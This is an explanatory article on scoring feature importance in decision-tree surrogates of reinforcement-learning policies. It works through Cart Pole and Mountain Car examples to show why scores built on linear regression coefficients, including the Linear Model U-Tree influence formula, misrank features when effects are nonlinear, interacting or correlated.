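# Feature importance in tree surrogates of neural policies, and why formulas built for linear models break down

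## What is a tree surrogate, and what does it mean to score its inputs?

A tree surrogate is a decision tree fitted to the outputs of a neural network, so that people can read the network's behaviour as a chain of simple tests on its inputs. The technique is common in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Networks trained this way play video games and control machines, but people can learn little about the networks' behaviour from the numerical weights. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) counts 34 works that imitate such a network with a simpler model, 17 of which use a tree.

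Researchers who have the tree usually also want a score for each input that measures how much the behaviour depends on it, for example how much it depends on speed or position. Many formulas for these scores borrow an idea from linear regression, where an input's coefficient is the change in the output when that input rises by one unit. This idea works poorly for trees whose leaves predict constants or curves. Judging a formula requires knowing what the tree imitates, what data was used to build it, and what the score should describe.

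### States, actions and Q-values

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. The state is a list of numbers, called features. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and a neural policy is a neural network that computes such a rule.

Some networks output an action directly, or a probability for each action. Others, of which the best known is the Deep Q-Network (DQN), output Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards, usually with later rewards discounted by a constant factor per step. The policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value.

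Most experiments on scoring tree surrogates use two small control tasks. In Cart Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right with a fixed force to keep a pole balanced upright on it. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, part of the documentation for a widely used library of test environments, lists four features: cart position, cart velocity, pole angle and pole angular velocity. An episode ends when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre or the pole leans more than 12 degrees. The agent earns one point for every step the pole stays up. The current version stops after 500 steps, according to a reimplementation in OCaml's *package fehu*, but older experiments often stopped at 200, which made 200 the maximum score.

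Mountain Car has only two features, the position and velocity of a car in a valley. The agent can push left, push right or not push at all, and must reach a flag on top of the right-hand hill. The Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* sets the force of a push at 0.001 and gravity at 0.0025, so the engine is too weak to climb the hill directly. The car has to roll back up the left slope to gather speed. The agent loses one point per step and an episode stops after 200 steps, so a score of −200 means the car never reached the flag.

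Q-values in Mountain Car are therefore negative, and values closer to zero mean that the flag is fewer steps away. *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (Liu, Schulte and colleagues, 2018) gives some of these values, extracted from a tree that imitates a DQN. In states where the car is moving left and has almost stopped, pushing right has the highest average Q-value of the three actions, at −29.4. In states where the car is nearing the top of the left hill at greater speed, pushing left has the highest average, at −25.2, because the extra height gives the car more speed on the way down.

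### From network to tree

The basic way to build a tree surrogate is to run the network, record states together with the network's outputs, and fit a tree to the records. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) follows this procedure almost exactly. It uses 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes, with 50 features per state, and fits one tree for each agent.

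Fitting the tree is ordinary supervised learning, most often with CART, a standard algorithm from the 1980s. CART starts with all the records in one group. It finds the feature and threshold that best separate records with different outputs, divides the group there, and repeats the search within each part. Each division is called a split, and the final groups are called leaves. When the network outputs Q-values, researchers commonly fit a separate tree for each action, and the agent takes the action whose tree predicts the highest value.

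Liu and colleagues tried two ways of choosing which states to record. They used the states that the DQN had met during training, about 150,000 transitions for Mountain Car and 70,000 for Cart Pole, and they also ran the finished network and recorded its behavior. The training records include many early states in which the network still acted badly, and a tree fitted evenly to all of them uses part of its capacity to reproduce those mistakes. Jhunjhunwala, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Policy Extraction via Online Q-Value Distillation*, use only the finished network. As it plays, a buffer collects the states and the Q-values for every action, and the algorithm updates the trees from the buffer before emptying it.

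Even a tree that plays well will make small errors when it controls the agent, and these can lead it into states that the network never visited and for which the tree has no data. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, address this by collecting data while the tree plays. In the first round the network controls the agent. In later rounds the latest tree does, while the network supplies the action it would have taken in each state the tree reaches. The records from every round go into one dataset, and CART fits each new tree to a sample of it. The sampling favours states where a wrong action would do more harm, measured by the gap between the Q-values of the network's action and the worst action. Bastani and colleagues report that using Q-values this way made the trees about ten times smaller than those from the same procedure without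 it.

*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) groups the visited states into clusters, draws cluster centres with equal probability, and adds a little random noise before querying the network. This keeps the states near the start of every episode from dominating the data.

An importance score summarises a distribution of states, and the recording procedure determines that distribution. Two teams could imitate the same network, apply the same formula and still rank the features differently because one sampled dangerous states more often.

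Researchers then check the tree in two ways. The first is fidelity, which measures how closely the tree's outputs match the network's. For discrete actions, fidelity is the share of fresh states in which the two choose the same action, and for Q-values it is an average error. The second is play performance, the average reward when the tree controls the agent. Liu and colleagues found that a tree can do well on one and poorly on the other.

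### Leaves and splits

In the simplest surrogate each leaf predicts a constant, either one action or one Q-value, and every split compares one feature with a threshold. Such a tree is easy to read when the features have physical meanings. *ReShap* (2026) shows trees for the LunarLander task that split on position, velocity, angle and leg contact. For Atari games, its trees have to split on 16 features that a neural network extracted from the screen, and a reader learns much less from a threshold on one of those.

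Trees can also be too large to read, which is a large part of why people want a score for each feature. The trees in the multi-agent study, for example, have about 1,800 splits at a depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a depth of 20.

A constant leaf is a crude device for imitating a Q-value that changes smoothly with the state. The tree has to build a staircase, with one leaf for every step. A linear leaf replaces the constant with a small regression:

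prediction = w0 + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … 

with a separate set of weights in each leaf. A tree with such leaves is a linear model tree; the one that Liu and colleagues introduced, the Linear Model U-Tree or LMUT, is the best known in this field. Linear leaves usually allow a smaller tree. Liu and colleagues ran one older algorithm, M5, with both types of leaf. On Mountain Car it needed about 780 constant leaves or 240 linear ones, and on Cart Pole about 615 or 155. The advantage is not guaranteed, though: on Flappy Bird, a game with 6,400 pixels as features, the version with linear leaves grew the larger tree, at 413 leaves against 226.

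A leaf can hold any function of the features, including nonlinear ones such as polynomials with squares and products. Statisticians described regression trees with polynomial leaves in 1994, and Liu and colleagues cite that work in support of their own linear leaves. Within a nonlinear leaf, a feature's effect can change in size or even direction from one state to the next.

Splits also vary in how many features they use. A split on one feature cuts the space of states parallel to an axis, but control problems often need a diagonal cut. For example, whether a leaning pole needs a push depends on both its angle and how fast the angle is changing. A pole that leans right but is swinging back quickly may need no push. One-feature splits can only approximate that diagonal boundary with a series of small steps. An oblique split compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, so a single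 split can follow the diagonal. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues combine two features at a time, as in 4·x1 + 7·x2 > 4, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues allow more than two.

An ordinary tree can also produce a diagonal boundary. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) adds a hand-made feature, the angle plus a constant times the angular velocity, and lets a standard algorithm split on it, which gives a tree with a depth of only seven. But as with oblique splits, any importance that a formula assigns to the new feature belongs to the angle and the angular velocity jointly, and someone has to decide how to divide it.

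The choice of split and the choice of leaf are independent of each other, and the main surrogates combine them differently.

| Surrogate | Each split uses | Each leaf holds | The tree outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | one feature | a constant | an action |
| Liu and colleagues | one feature | a linear function | the Q-value of one action |
| Jhunjhunwala and colleagues | two features | a constant | the Q-value of one action |
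| Lopez-Miguel and colleagues | one or more features | a linear function per action dimension | a continuous action |

### What a score describes

People use the phrase "feature importance" for answers to quite different questions, and a good deal of confusion about formulas starts there.

An attribution, which divides the credit for one prediction among the features, can be confused with an importance, which scores each feature over a whole distribution of states. Surveys such as *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020) often call these local and global explanations. The two can easily differ in Cart Pole. When the cart is at 2.3, just short of the limit, its position may determine which way to push. But a competent policy seldom lets the cart get that far, so position can still have a low importance over the states the agent usually visits. Averaging attributions doesn't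 automatically give an importance either, because the attributions of a feature that raises the output in half of the states and lowers it in the rest can average to zero.

Attributions are also less settled than their precise scores make them look. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The paper traces much of the disagreement to assumptions that users rarely see, such as which reference input a method compares the prediction with.

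A score computed on the tree describes the tree and may not hold for the network. Suppose that two features rise and fall together in every recorded state. The network may use both, but a tree can reproduce the network's outputs by splitting on only one of them, and a score based on the tree's structure will then give the other feature zero. In an extreme case from *ReShap*, the networks trained with one algorithm, A2C, took the same action throughout the recorded play of both Atari games, so the fitted tree was a single leaf. That leaf matches the network on every recorded state and depends on no feature. The network may still depend on the screen, because it might act differently in states that the recording missed. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues proposed checking whether the tree's scores hold for the network by comparing them with scores computed on the network itself.

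The inputs a model uses may differ from those that matter for success in the task. In Cart Pole, cart position matters whatever the policy does, because the episode ends if the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. A badly trained network might ignore position and let the cart drift off the track. The correct importance of position *in that policy* would be zero, and knowing this would help locate the fault. Sarpong and Commey similarly distinguish attribution from causal effect: most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference, and can be used to predict the effect of an intervention only under further assumptions about how the data arise.

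Published work does not always keep these questions apart. Liu and colleagues support their scores by noting that the top-ranked features match the common understanding of the two tasks. This match offers some reassurance if the network has learned the task well, but it is weak evidence for the formula, because a formula that only picked out the physically important variables would pass the same test even if the network did not use them.

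### An example with a known answer

Trained policies make awkward test cases for a formula, since nobody knows the right ranking in advance. A made-up function avoids the problem:

y = x1² + 0.2·x2

Here x1 and x2 are independent and uniform on [−1, 1], so neither can serve as a proxy for the other. We can treat y as a Q-value and x1 and x2 as the two features of a state. The function is fully known, so we don't have to infer what a network computes. The x1 term ranges from 0 to 1, while the x2 term ranges only from −0.2 to 0.2. x1 therefore clearly matters more, but some of the formulas in use rank x2 first.

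## When does a linear coefficient measure importance?

The quickest way to rank x2 first is to fit a linear regression to y and compare the two coefficients. This is reasonable to try because, when a model is linear and its inputs vary independently, the coefficients exactly describe each input's contribution to the output. The same scores become unreliable when people apply them to models that break either condition.

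### Five scores from one regression

Suppose that, over some set of Mountain Car states, the Q-value of pushing right were exactly linear:

Q = −20 + 10·position + 200·velocity

The numbers are invented. Suppose also that position and velocity vary independently, that position has a mean of −0.5, roughly the bottom of the valley, and a standard deviation of 0.3, and that velocity has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The last two rows of the table are attributions, which are calculated for a particular state. Here the car is at position 0, about halfway up the right-hand hill, moving right at 0.03.

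| Score | Formula | Position | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient | w | 10 | 200 |
| Standardised coefficient | w·sd(x)/sd(Q) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Squared standardised coefficient | w²·Var(x)/Var(Q) | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Coefficient times value | w·x | 0 | 6 |
| Coefficient times deviation from the mean | w·(x − mean) | 5 | 6 |

The raw coefficients make velocity look twenty times as important as position, but the car's top speed is 0.07, so velocity never rises by anything close to the full unit that its coefficient refers to. The ratio also depends on the units. If velocity were measured as distance per ten steps instead of per step, its coefficient would fall to 20 without any change in Q. *Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer* (Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues, 2008) gives an example in which four inputs all have a coefficient of 2 but account for about 3, 13, 30 and 53 percent of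 the output's variance, because their standard deviations are 1, 2, 3 and 4.

The standardised coefficient removes the units. It is the number of standard deviations Q changes when the feature changes by one standard deviation. Authors do not always use the term this way. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) uses it for the absolute t-statistic, which is the absolute value of the coefficient divided by its standard error. This statistic grows with the number of records as well as the size of the effect.

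Q in the example state is −14, the sum of the intercept, −20, and the two contributions from coefficient times value, 0 and 6. The contributions from coefficient times deviation, 5 and 6, add up to 11, the difference between −14 and the average Q of −25. Van de Wiel, Amestoy and Hoogland (2023) derive a formula in *Linked shrinkage to improve estimation of interaction effects in regression models* which implies that the Shapley value, a more general attribution, equals coefficient times deviation in a linear model without interactions.

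### Why the squares are shares of variance

These last attributions average to zero over many states, but their squares do not. The mean of (w·(x − mean))² is w²·Var(x), which is 9 for position and 16 for velocity. These add up to 25, the variance of Q.

The sum comes out exactly because of how variances add. For a linear model with two inputs,

Var(y) = w1²·Var(x1) + w2²·Var(x2) + 2·w1·w2·Cov(x1, x2)

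The intercept drops out because a constant does not vary. Independent inputs have a covariance of zero, so the last term vanishes as well. Dividing the rest by Var(y) gives

1 = w1²·Var(x1)/Var(y) + w2²·Var(x2)/Var(y)

and each term on the right is the square of a standardised coefficient. Position therefore accounts for 36 percent of the variance of Q and velocity for 64 percent. The unsquared coefficients, 0.6 and 0.8, add up to 1.4 and are not shares of anything.

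With more inputs, the formula has one squared term for each input and one covariance term for each pair. When the inputs are independent, the squared terms sum to R², the share of the output's variance that the regression reproduces, which is less than 1 if the regression misses part of the output. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, points out that relative importance has a single simple answer when the inputs are uncorrelated, and that several formulas that otherwise disagree all give it.

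Variance is only one possible measure of importance. Saltelli warns in *Sensitivity Analysis for Importance Assessment* that it may be a poor summary for someone who cares about the tails of the output, and a control policy's crashes may lie in those tails.

### Units, zero points and recorded states

A standardised coefficient depends on how much the input varies across the recorded states. Saltelli wants a measure of importance to do this, because an input that barely varies can have little effect on the variation in the output. But if a policy balances a pole well, the pole's angle barely varies in the records, so its standardised coefficient can be small even if the network responds strongly to small changes in angle. A policy that has the same raw coefficients but balances the pole less well lets it swing further, so the angle gets a higher score.

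Coefficient times value has a different weakness: it needs a meaningful zero. Position scores 0 in the table only because the designers of Mountain Car put the zero halfway up a hill. If they had measured position from the bottom of the valley, the same car in the same place would score 5 and the intercept would be −25. The coefficient times the feature's mean has the same problem. Grömping attributes this score to the political scientist Christopher Achen, who called it level importance. Velocity has a level importance of zero here because the car moves left as much as it moves right.

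Multiplying a coefficient by the feature's deviation from its mean gives the same result wherever the feature's zero point is, because moving the zero shifts the value and the mean equally. Using this product to measure importance still assumes that the mean is a sensible baseline. Sarpong and Commey list the all-zeros input and the population mean as two common baselines, but the agent may never visit either state.

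### One slope for a curve

Changing the units or the baseline does not make the linear coefficients measure importance for y = x1² + 0.2·x2. The slope of y in x1 is 2·x1, which runs from −2 at x1 = −1 to 2 at x1 = 1, but a linear regression gives x1 a single coefficient. With independent inputs, that coefficient is the covariance of x1 and y divided by the variance of x1. The covariance is the average of x1·x1², or x1³, which is 0 because the negative and positive cubes cancel over [−1, 1]. The coefficient of x1 is therefore 0, and the best linear fit is y = 1/3 + 0.2·x2.

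Every score in the table is then zero for x1. Both attributions are zero in every state, including x1 = 1, where x1² is at its maximum.

The two terms of y are independent, so we can compute the correct variance shares directly. The variance of x1² is the mean of x1⁴ minus the square of the mean of x1², which is 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45, or about 0.089. The variance of 0.2·x2 is 0.04/3, or about 0.013. So x1 accounts for 87 percent of the variance and x2 for 13 percent.

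These shares are examples of first-order Sobol indices, a measure from sensitivity analysis, the field that studies how uncertainty in a model's inputs affects its output. The index for x1 is

S1 = Var(E[y | x1]) / Var(y)

where E[y | x1] is the average of y when x1 has a fixed value and everything else varies. Saltelli and colleagues explain it with a scatterplot of the output against one input. Cut the plot into thin vertical slices, take the average output in each slice, and see how much the averages vary. For x1 the averages follow x1² and range from 0 to 1. For x2 they follow 1/3 + 0.2·x2 and range only from 0.13 to 0.53.

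*The Csiszár order for ranking the importance of input random variables* (2026) notes that, in a linear model with independent inputs, each first-order Sobol index equals the squared correlation between the input and the output. That squared correlation is also the squared standardised coefficient. Outside linear models, the index and the squared coefficient differ. According to *Asymptotic confidence interval for R2 in multiple linear regression* (2024), this is because a Sobol index uses the best prediction of the output by any function of the input, while a share of R² uses the best prediction by a function of a fixed form, such as a straight line.

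The cancellation in x1² also occurs in other functions. *Computing Global Sensitivity Measures from Given Samples* applies a score based on linear correlation to the Ishigami function, a standard test case with three inputs, and adds a fourth input that has no effect. The score is 0.1936 for the first input, 0.0000 for the second, and 0.0026 for both the third and the fourth, although the second and third both influence the output.

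According to *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (2015), the coefficients of a linear fit are a valid metric when the function is smooth and monotonic in each input, meaning that it never changes direction. The best straight line through x³ on [−1, 1] captures 84 percent of its variance. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) describes a common fix for such curves, replacing every value with its rank before fitting the line. Ranks do not help with x1², because the output is high at both ends of the range.

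### Interactions

Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In Mountain Car, for example, moving left is useful on the valley floor but harmful just short of the flag.

The simplest case is y = x1·x2, with both inputs again uniform on [−1, 1]. The slope in x1 is x2, which averages to zero, so the regression coefficient of x1 is zero. By symmetry, so is the coefficient of x2. The first-order Sobol indices are also zero, because fixing either input at any value leaves the average output at zero.

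Sensitivity analysts therefore also compute a total-effect index, which includes an input's own share of the variance and the whole of every interaction involving that input. In y = x1·x2, both inputs have a total effect of 1. Saltelli and colleagues give a less extreme example, a weighted sum of four uncertain quantities with uncertain weights. The fourth weight has a standardised coefficient of 0 and a first-order index of 0, but a total effect of 0.58. Only a total effect of zero shows that an input has no influence.

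Adding products such as x1·x2 to the regression improves the fit but makes the coefficients harder to use as scores. An input now has several coefficients, and the analyst must decide how to combine them. The original coefficient also changes meaning. van de Wiel and colleagues explain that, when the inputs are centred on their means, a coefficient of zero indicates only that the input has no effect when all the others are at their averages. In their model of cholesterol levels, the effect of age differed clearly between men and women, so no single coefficient for age describes both.

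### Correlated inputs

The states in a recording come from connected episodes under one policy, so their features are rarely independent. The covariance term therefore stays in the formula, and it is a joint contribution of two features.

If position and velocity in the linear Mountain Car example have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of Q rises from 25 to 37, because the covariance term adds 12. The squared standardised coefficients are then 9/37 and 16/37, which add up to only 68 percent of the variance. With a correlation of −0.5, the variance falls to 13, and velocity's "share" is 16/13, or 123 percent.

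In 1980 Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed a method for dividing the joint part, and statisticians now call the method LMG after their initials. It adds features to the regression one at a time and credits each with the resulting increase in explained variance. That increase depends on the order in which features are added, so LMG averages each feature's increases over every possible order.

| Order of entry | Added by position | Added by velocity |
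|---|---|---|
| Position, then velocity | 25 | 12 |
| Velocity, then position | 6.75 | 30.25 |
| Average | 15.9 | 21.1 |
| Share of variance | 43% | 57% |

The feature that enters first is credited with the whole joint part and some of the variance the other feature would explain alone. Each row of additions still sums to 37, so the averages do too, and no share can be negative.

Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, describe how researchers in different fields rediscovered the method several times under other names. The method is the Shapley value, with R² as the quantity divided among the features. The paper also shows that the number of regressions doubles with each added feature. Ten features require 1,024 regressions, and the 50 features of the multi-agent policies in the previous section would require about a quadrillion.

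LMG also gives credit to features that the fitted formula ignores. If the coefficient of position were zero and the correlation were still 0.5, position would receive 12.5 percent of the variance, because it predicts velocity and so explains part of Q whenever it enters first. Grömping defends this where the score has a causal purpose. Position might influence Q through velocity, and then it deserves some credit. If velocity influences position instead, position deserves none, but the regression looks the same in both cases. Barry Feldman's alternative, PMVD, weights the orders of entry so that a feature with a zero coefficient gets no credit. In Grömping's simulations with four features, PMVD's estimates varied distinctly more from sample to sample than LMG's when the features were positively correlated.

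The choice of importance measure for a surrogate depends on whether the score should describe the surrogate itself or the network it imitates. If the score should describe what the surrogate computes, a feature with no coefficient should score zero. But if someone suspects that the network uses position and the surrogate has substituted velocity, they have a reason to prefer LMG, which can give position a nonzero score even when it has no coefficient.

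LMG divides a measure of fit among the features, and the classical R² suits Q-values better than discrete actions. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend a version of R² based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. This version equals the classical R² in linear regression and also works for outcomes with two options, such as pushing left or right.

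### R² as a warning

In most uses of regression, a low R² can mean that the data are noisy. The Q-values of a trained network contain no measurement noise, so any variance that a regression on all the inputs misses must come from curves or interactions. Saltelli and colleagues treat R² as the fraction of a model that is linear. They suggest that when R² is 0.9, an analyst can use the standardised coefficients and leave the remaining 10 percent of the variance unexplained. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* repeats a more lenient rule of thumb, that R² should be at least 0.7 to rank inputs this way. For y = x1² + 0.2·x2, R² is 0.13, which is low enough to discard the ranking.

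A higher R² does not guarantee a fair score for every input. Iooss and Lemaître analyse a model of the cost of a dyke that protects an industrial site from a river. A screening test, which changed one input at a time from many starting points, found that the dyke's height strongly influenced the cost. The linear regression had an R² of 0.70, just enough to satisfy the rule of thumb, but gave the height a squared standardised coefficient of 0.00. The likely reason is that a higher dyke costs more to build but prevents expensive floods, and these effects offset each other in a single slope. The R² indicates that the regression leaves 30 percent of the variance unexplained, but not which inputs account for it. The regression used only 100 runs of the model, and Iooss and Lemaître caution that another sample could give noticeably different values.

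R² also depends on the states in the sample. If the records for y = x1² + 0.2·x2 contained only states with x1 between 0 and 1, the best linear fit would give x1 a coefficient of 1, and R² would be 0.95. With x1 between −1 and 0, the coefficient would be −1 and R² would be the same. A tree that splits at x1 = 0 can fit one of these lines in each of its two leaves, but the average of the two x1 coefficients is again 0.

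## How do importance formulas for trees with linear leaves work, and where do they fail?

Coefficients from different leaves can cancel when averaged, so researchers score linear model trees in other ways. Liu and colleagues calculate each feature's importance over the whole tree by combining the coefficients with the amount by which each split reduces the variance of the Q-values. Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022), in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, calculate an attribution for a single state by multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value in that state. Both calculations take almost no time once the tree exists, but the importance formula mostly omits the regressions in the leaves, and the attribution formula omits the splits.

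### How an LMUT grows

Liu and colleagues build one tree per action, each starting as a single leaf with a linear regression. The trained DQN then plays, taking random actions at first and gradually more of its own choices, while the algorithm collects a batch of records. The algorithm passes each record down the tree for that record's action to a leaf, then updates the leaf's regression by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the squared error.

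When the updates no longer improve a leaf's fit enough, the algorithm looks for a split. *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning* (Green and Sheppard, 2024) describes the search. The algorithm sorts the leaf's records by one feature, tries a cut halfway between each pair of neighbouring values, and computes the variance of the Q-values on each side. It averages the two variances, weighting each by the number of records on its side. It repeats this for every other feature and keeps the cut with the lowest average.

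This rule depends on how much the Q-values vary on each side of the cut, not on how well a linear regression would fit them. Liu and colleagues tried choosing the split that most improved the regressions, but they cite earlier work in which this made the final tree harder to understand. They also tried a statistical test that compares the full distributions of Q-values on the two sides. Its running time grows with the square of the number of records, while the variance rule's grows only linearly, so they chose variance.

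Each new leaf starts with its parent's weights and continues training from there. Green and Sheppard got very poor performance this way. They suggest this was because the parent learned its weights partly from records that now belong to the other leaf. They started each new leaf from small random weights instead.

### The influence formula

When a node N splits on feature f, Liu and colleagues credit f with

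influence = (1 + wf² / (w1² + w2² + … + wJ²)) × (variance at N − average variance of N's children)

Here w1 to wJ are the weights of the J features in the regression at N, wf is the weight of the feature that the node splits on, and the average again counts each child in proportion to its number of records. The first bracket is a weight factor and the second is a variance reduction. A feature's total influence is the sum of its influences at all the nodes that split on it.

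The formula needs weights at nodes that have already split, but a finished linear model tree uses regressions only in its leaves. Every internal node of an LMUT was once a leaf, so the software can store the weights the node had before it split. Green and Sheppard do store them, to check whether removing branches from the finished tree lowers its error. For a tree from another algorithm, someone would have to fit new regressions at the internal nodes, and the results could differ. Stored weights reflect only the records that arrived before the split and how far gradient descent had adjusted the weights by then. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the feature's value. Mountain Car's velocity never exceeds 0.07, so its weight can change slowly and may still be far from its best value when the node splits.

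The weight factor also depends on units. In the invented example from the previous section, Q = −20 + 10·position + 200·velocity, the squared weights are 100 and 40,000, so the factor is 1.998 for a split on velocity and 1.002 for a split on position. Measuring velocity as distance per ten steps changes the factors to 1.8 for velocity and 1.2 for position, and measuring it per hundred steps changes them to 1.04 and 1.96. The variance reduction doesn't depend on units, because rescaling a feature moves the threshold but leaves the same records on each side of the split.

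With J features, the factors at a node average 1 + 1/J, which is 1.5 for the two features of Mountain Car but 1.0002 for the 6,400 pixels of Flappy Bird. The influence of a typical pixel in Flappy Bird is therefore almost exactly its variance reduction.

### Small nodes count as much as large ones

Liu and colleagues add up the variance reductions regardless of how many records each node holds. Suppose the root of a tree holds 10,000 records and its split on velocity reduces the variance by 10. A deeper node holds 100 records, and its split on position reduces the variance there by 50. Ignoring the weight factor, position scores five times as much as velocity, even though its split affects only one percent of the records.

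The standard score for trees with constant leaves, impurity importance, avoids this. *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (2023) defines it as a weighted average of the impurity decreases across all splits on a feature. With weights equal to each node's share of the records, velocity would score 10 and position 0.5. The weighted reductions over the whole tree also cannot add up to more than the variance of the Q-values, while the unweighted sum has no such limit.

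Liu and colleagues' scores for Cart Pole add up to 48,755, which may show this effect. If episodes stopped at 200 steps, the true Q-values lay between 0 and 200, and their variance could not exceed 10,000. The weight factor can at most double that, and if the scores cover the trees for both actions, the maximum doubles again to 40,000. Either nodes with few records contributed a large part of the total, or the network's Q-values were well outside the true range, which can happen with a DQN.

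### What the published rankings depend on

The weight factor is always between 1 and 2, so a feature's total variance reduction is between half its published influence and all of it. Readers can use these bounds to check how much the regression weights could have affected the published rankings.

| Task | Feature | Published influence | Possible variance reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Velocity | 376.86 | 188 to 377 |
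| Mountain Car | Position | 171.28 | 86 to 171 |
| Cart Pole | Pole angle | 30,541.54 | 15,271 to 30,542 |
| Cart Pole | Cart velocity | 8,087.68 | 4,044 to 8,088 |
| Cart Pole | Cart position | 7,171.71 | 3,586 to 7,172 |
| Cart Pole | Pole velocity | 2,953.73 | 1,477 to 2,954 |

The weights could have reversed the order of two features only if their scores differed by less than a factor of 2. In Cart Pole, only cart velocity and cart position are that close, with scores that differ by a factor of 1.13. Pole angle would rank first and pole velocity last with any weights. In Mountain Car, the two features' scores differ by a factor of 2.2, so velocity would still rank first on variance reduction alone.

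In Mountain Car, the size of the gap between velocity and position is less certain than their order. If velocity had by far the larger weight at every node, as its units suggest, its factor would be close to 2 and position's close to 1. The variance reductions would then be nearly equal, at about 188 and 171, and most of the published gap would come from the choice of units.

The rankings therefore come from the splits, except for second and third place in Cart Pole. The linear leaves contribute almost nothing to the rankings, even though they distinguish an LMUT from an ordinary regression tree. In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues leave out the weight factor and describe influence as the total variance reduction of the Q-values.

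### A tree that fits well and scores zero

The earlier example, y = x1² + 0.2·x2, shows the cost of ignoring the leaves. A tree that splits once, at x1 = 0, has these two regressions in its leaves:

x1 < 0: prediction = −1/6 − x1 + 0.2·x2

x1 ≥ 0: prediction = −1/6 + x1 + 0.2·x2

This small tree has an R² of 0.95, so it is a good surrogate, but the formula gives both features an influence of 0. The variance of y is 0.102 over the whole range of x1 and also 0.102 within each half, because x1² takes the same values on both sides of zero. The split therefore doesn't reduce the variance, and multiplying by the weight factor still gives 0. x2 scores 0 because the tree never splits on it.

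An LMUT would not contain this split, because its splitting rule is based on variance reduction and a cut at x1 = 0 gives none. With unlimited data and exact regressions, the first cut would be at x1 = 0.71 or −0.71, which are equally good. The table shows how the tree grows from the cut at 0.71 when each later split is made in the leaf with the largest error.

| Leaves | Latest split | R² | Influence of x1 | Influence of x2 |
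|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | x1 at 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.028 | 0 |
| 3 | x1 at −0.65 | 0.87 | 0.107 | 0 |
| 4 | x2 at 0 | 0.87 | 0.107 | 0.019 |

With three leaves, the LMUT still fits worse than the two-leaf tree above. The third split, on x2, changes no predictions, because the effect of x2 is linear and the regressions already fit it correctly. But x2 gets its entire score from this split. With four leaves, the scores divide 85 to 15, close to the correct variance shares of 87 to 13. If growth had stopped at three leaves, x2 would have had no importance, although the tree would have made the same predictions.

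A rule that minimises the error of the leaf regressions would cut at x1 = 0 immediately, because that cut reduces the squared error by 94 percent. Such rules are common in other linear model trees. Gjærum and colleagues use one in their docking study, and *Linear Aggregation in Tree-based Estimators* (2019) adapts the usual splitting algorithm to find the best cuts for linear leaves. Applying the influence formula to one of these trees can give an important feature a score of zero.

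Replacing the variance reduction with the reduction in regression error would give x1 credit for the split at 0, but x2 would still get none, because a single regression at the root already captures its whole effect. In the linear Mountain Car example, one leaf reproduces the Q-value exactly, so an error-based rule never splits, and position and velocity both score zero. The leaf's coefficients are a good measure of importance in this case, but the formula does not use them.

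More generally, better leaf regressions leave less error for the splits to reduce, so a feature can lose influence just because the leaves describe its effect well. The low score for pole velocity in Cart Pole could be an example, since a good policy needs that feature to balance the pole. The published scores do not show whether the network makes little use of pole velocity or the leaf regressions account for most of its effect.

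In Flappy Bird, the trees from the training records had about 580 leaves. A tree of that size splits on at most 579 different pixels, so more than 5,800 of the 6,400 pixels must have zero importance, even though every leaf regression has a weight for each of them. Liu and colleagues found the most influential pixels in the top left, where the bird is likely to be, and concluded that locating the bird is important.

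The problem is probably milder in the large trees that Liu and colleagues grew than in the two-leaf example. Their Mountain Car trees had between 450 and 620 leaves for only two features. Each leaf covers a small region in which the Q-value varies little, so the splits account for much of the behaviour and the scores resemble an unweighted version of impurity importance. But the argument for linear leaves was that they allow smaller trees, and the formula leaves out more when the tree is smaller.

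### Attributions from a single leaf

Gjærum and colleagues score the features separately for every state. They find the leaf that the state reaches, take that leaf's regression, and compute

attribution of f = af·xf / (|a1·x1| + |a2·x2| + … )

where af is the coefficient of feature f in that leaf and xf is the feature's value. This is coefficient times value from the previous section, divided by the total size of all the contributions. A positive attribution means that the feature pushes the output up and a negative one that it pushes the output down. Their absolute values add up to 1.

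In the tree that splits at x1 = 0, the state x1 = 0.5, x2 = 1 reaches the right leaf, where the coefficients are 1 and 0.2. The contributions are 0.5 and 0.2, so the attributions are 0.71 for x1 and 0.29 for x2. Unlike the influence formula, this one gives both features a nonzero attribution, and changing a feature's units doesn't change the attributions because the coefficient scales inversely.

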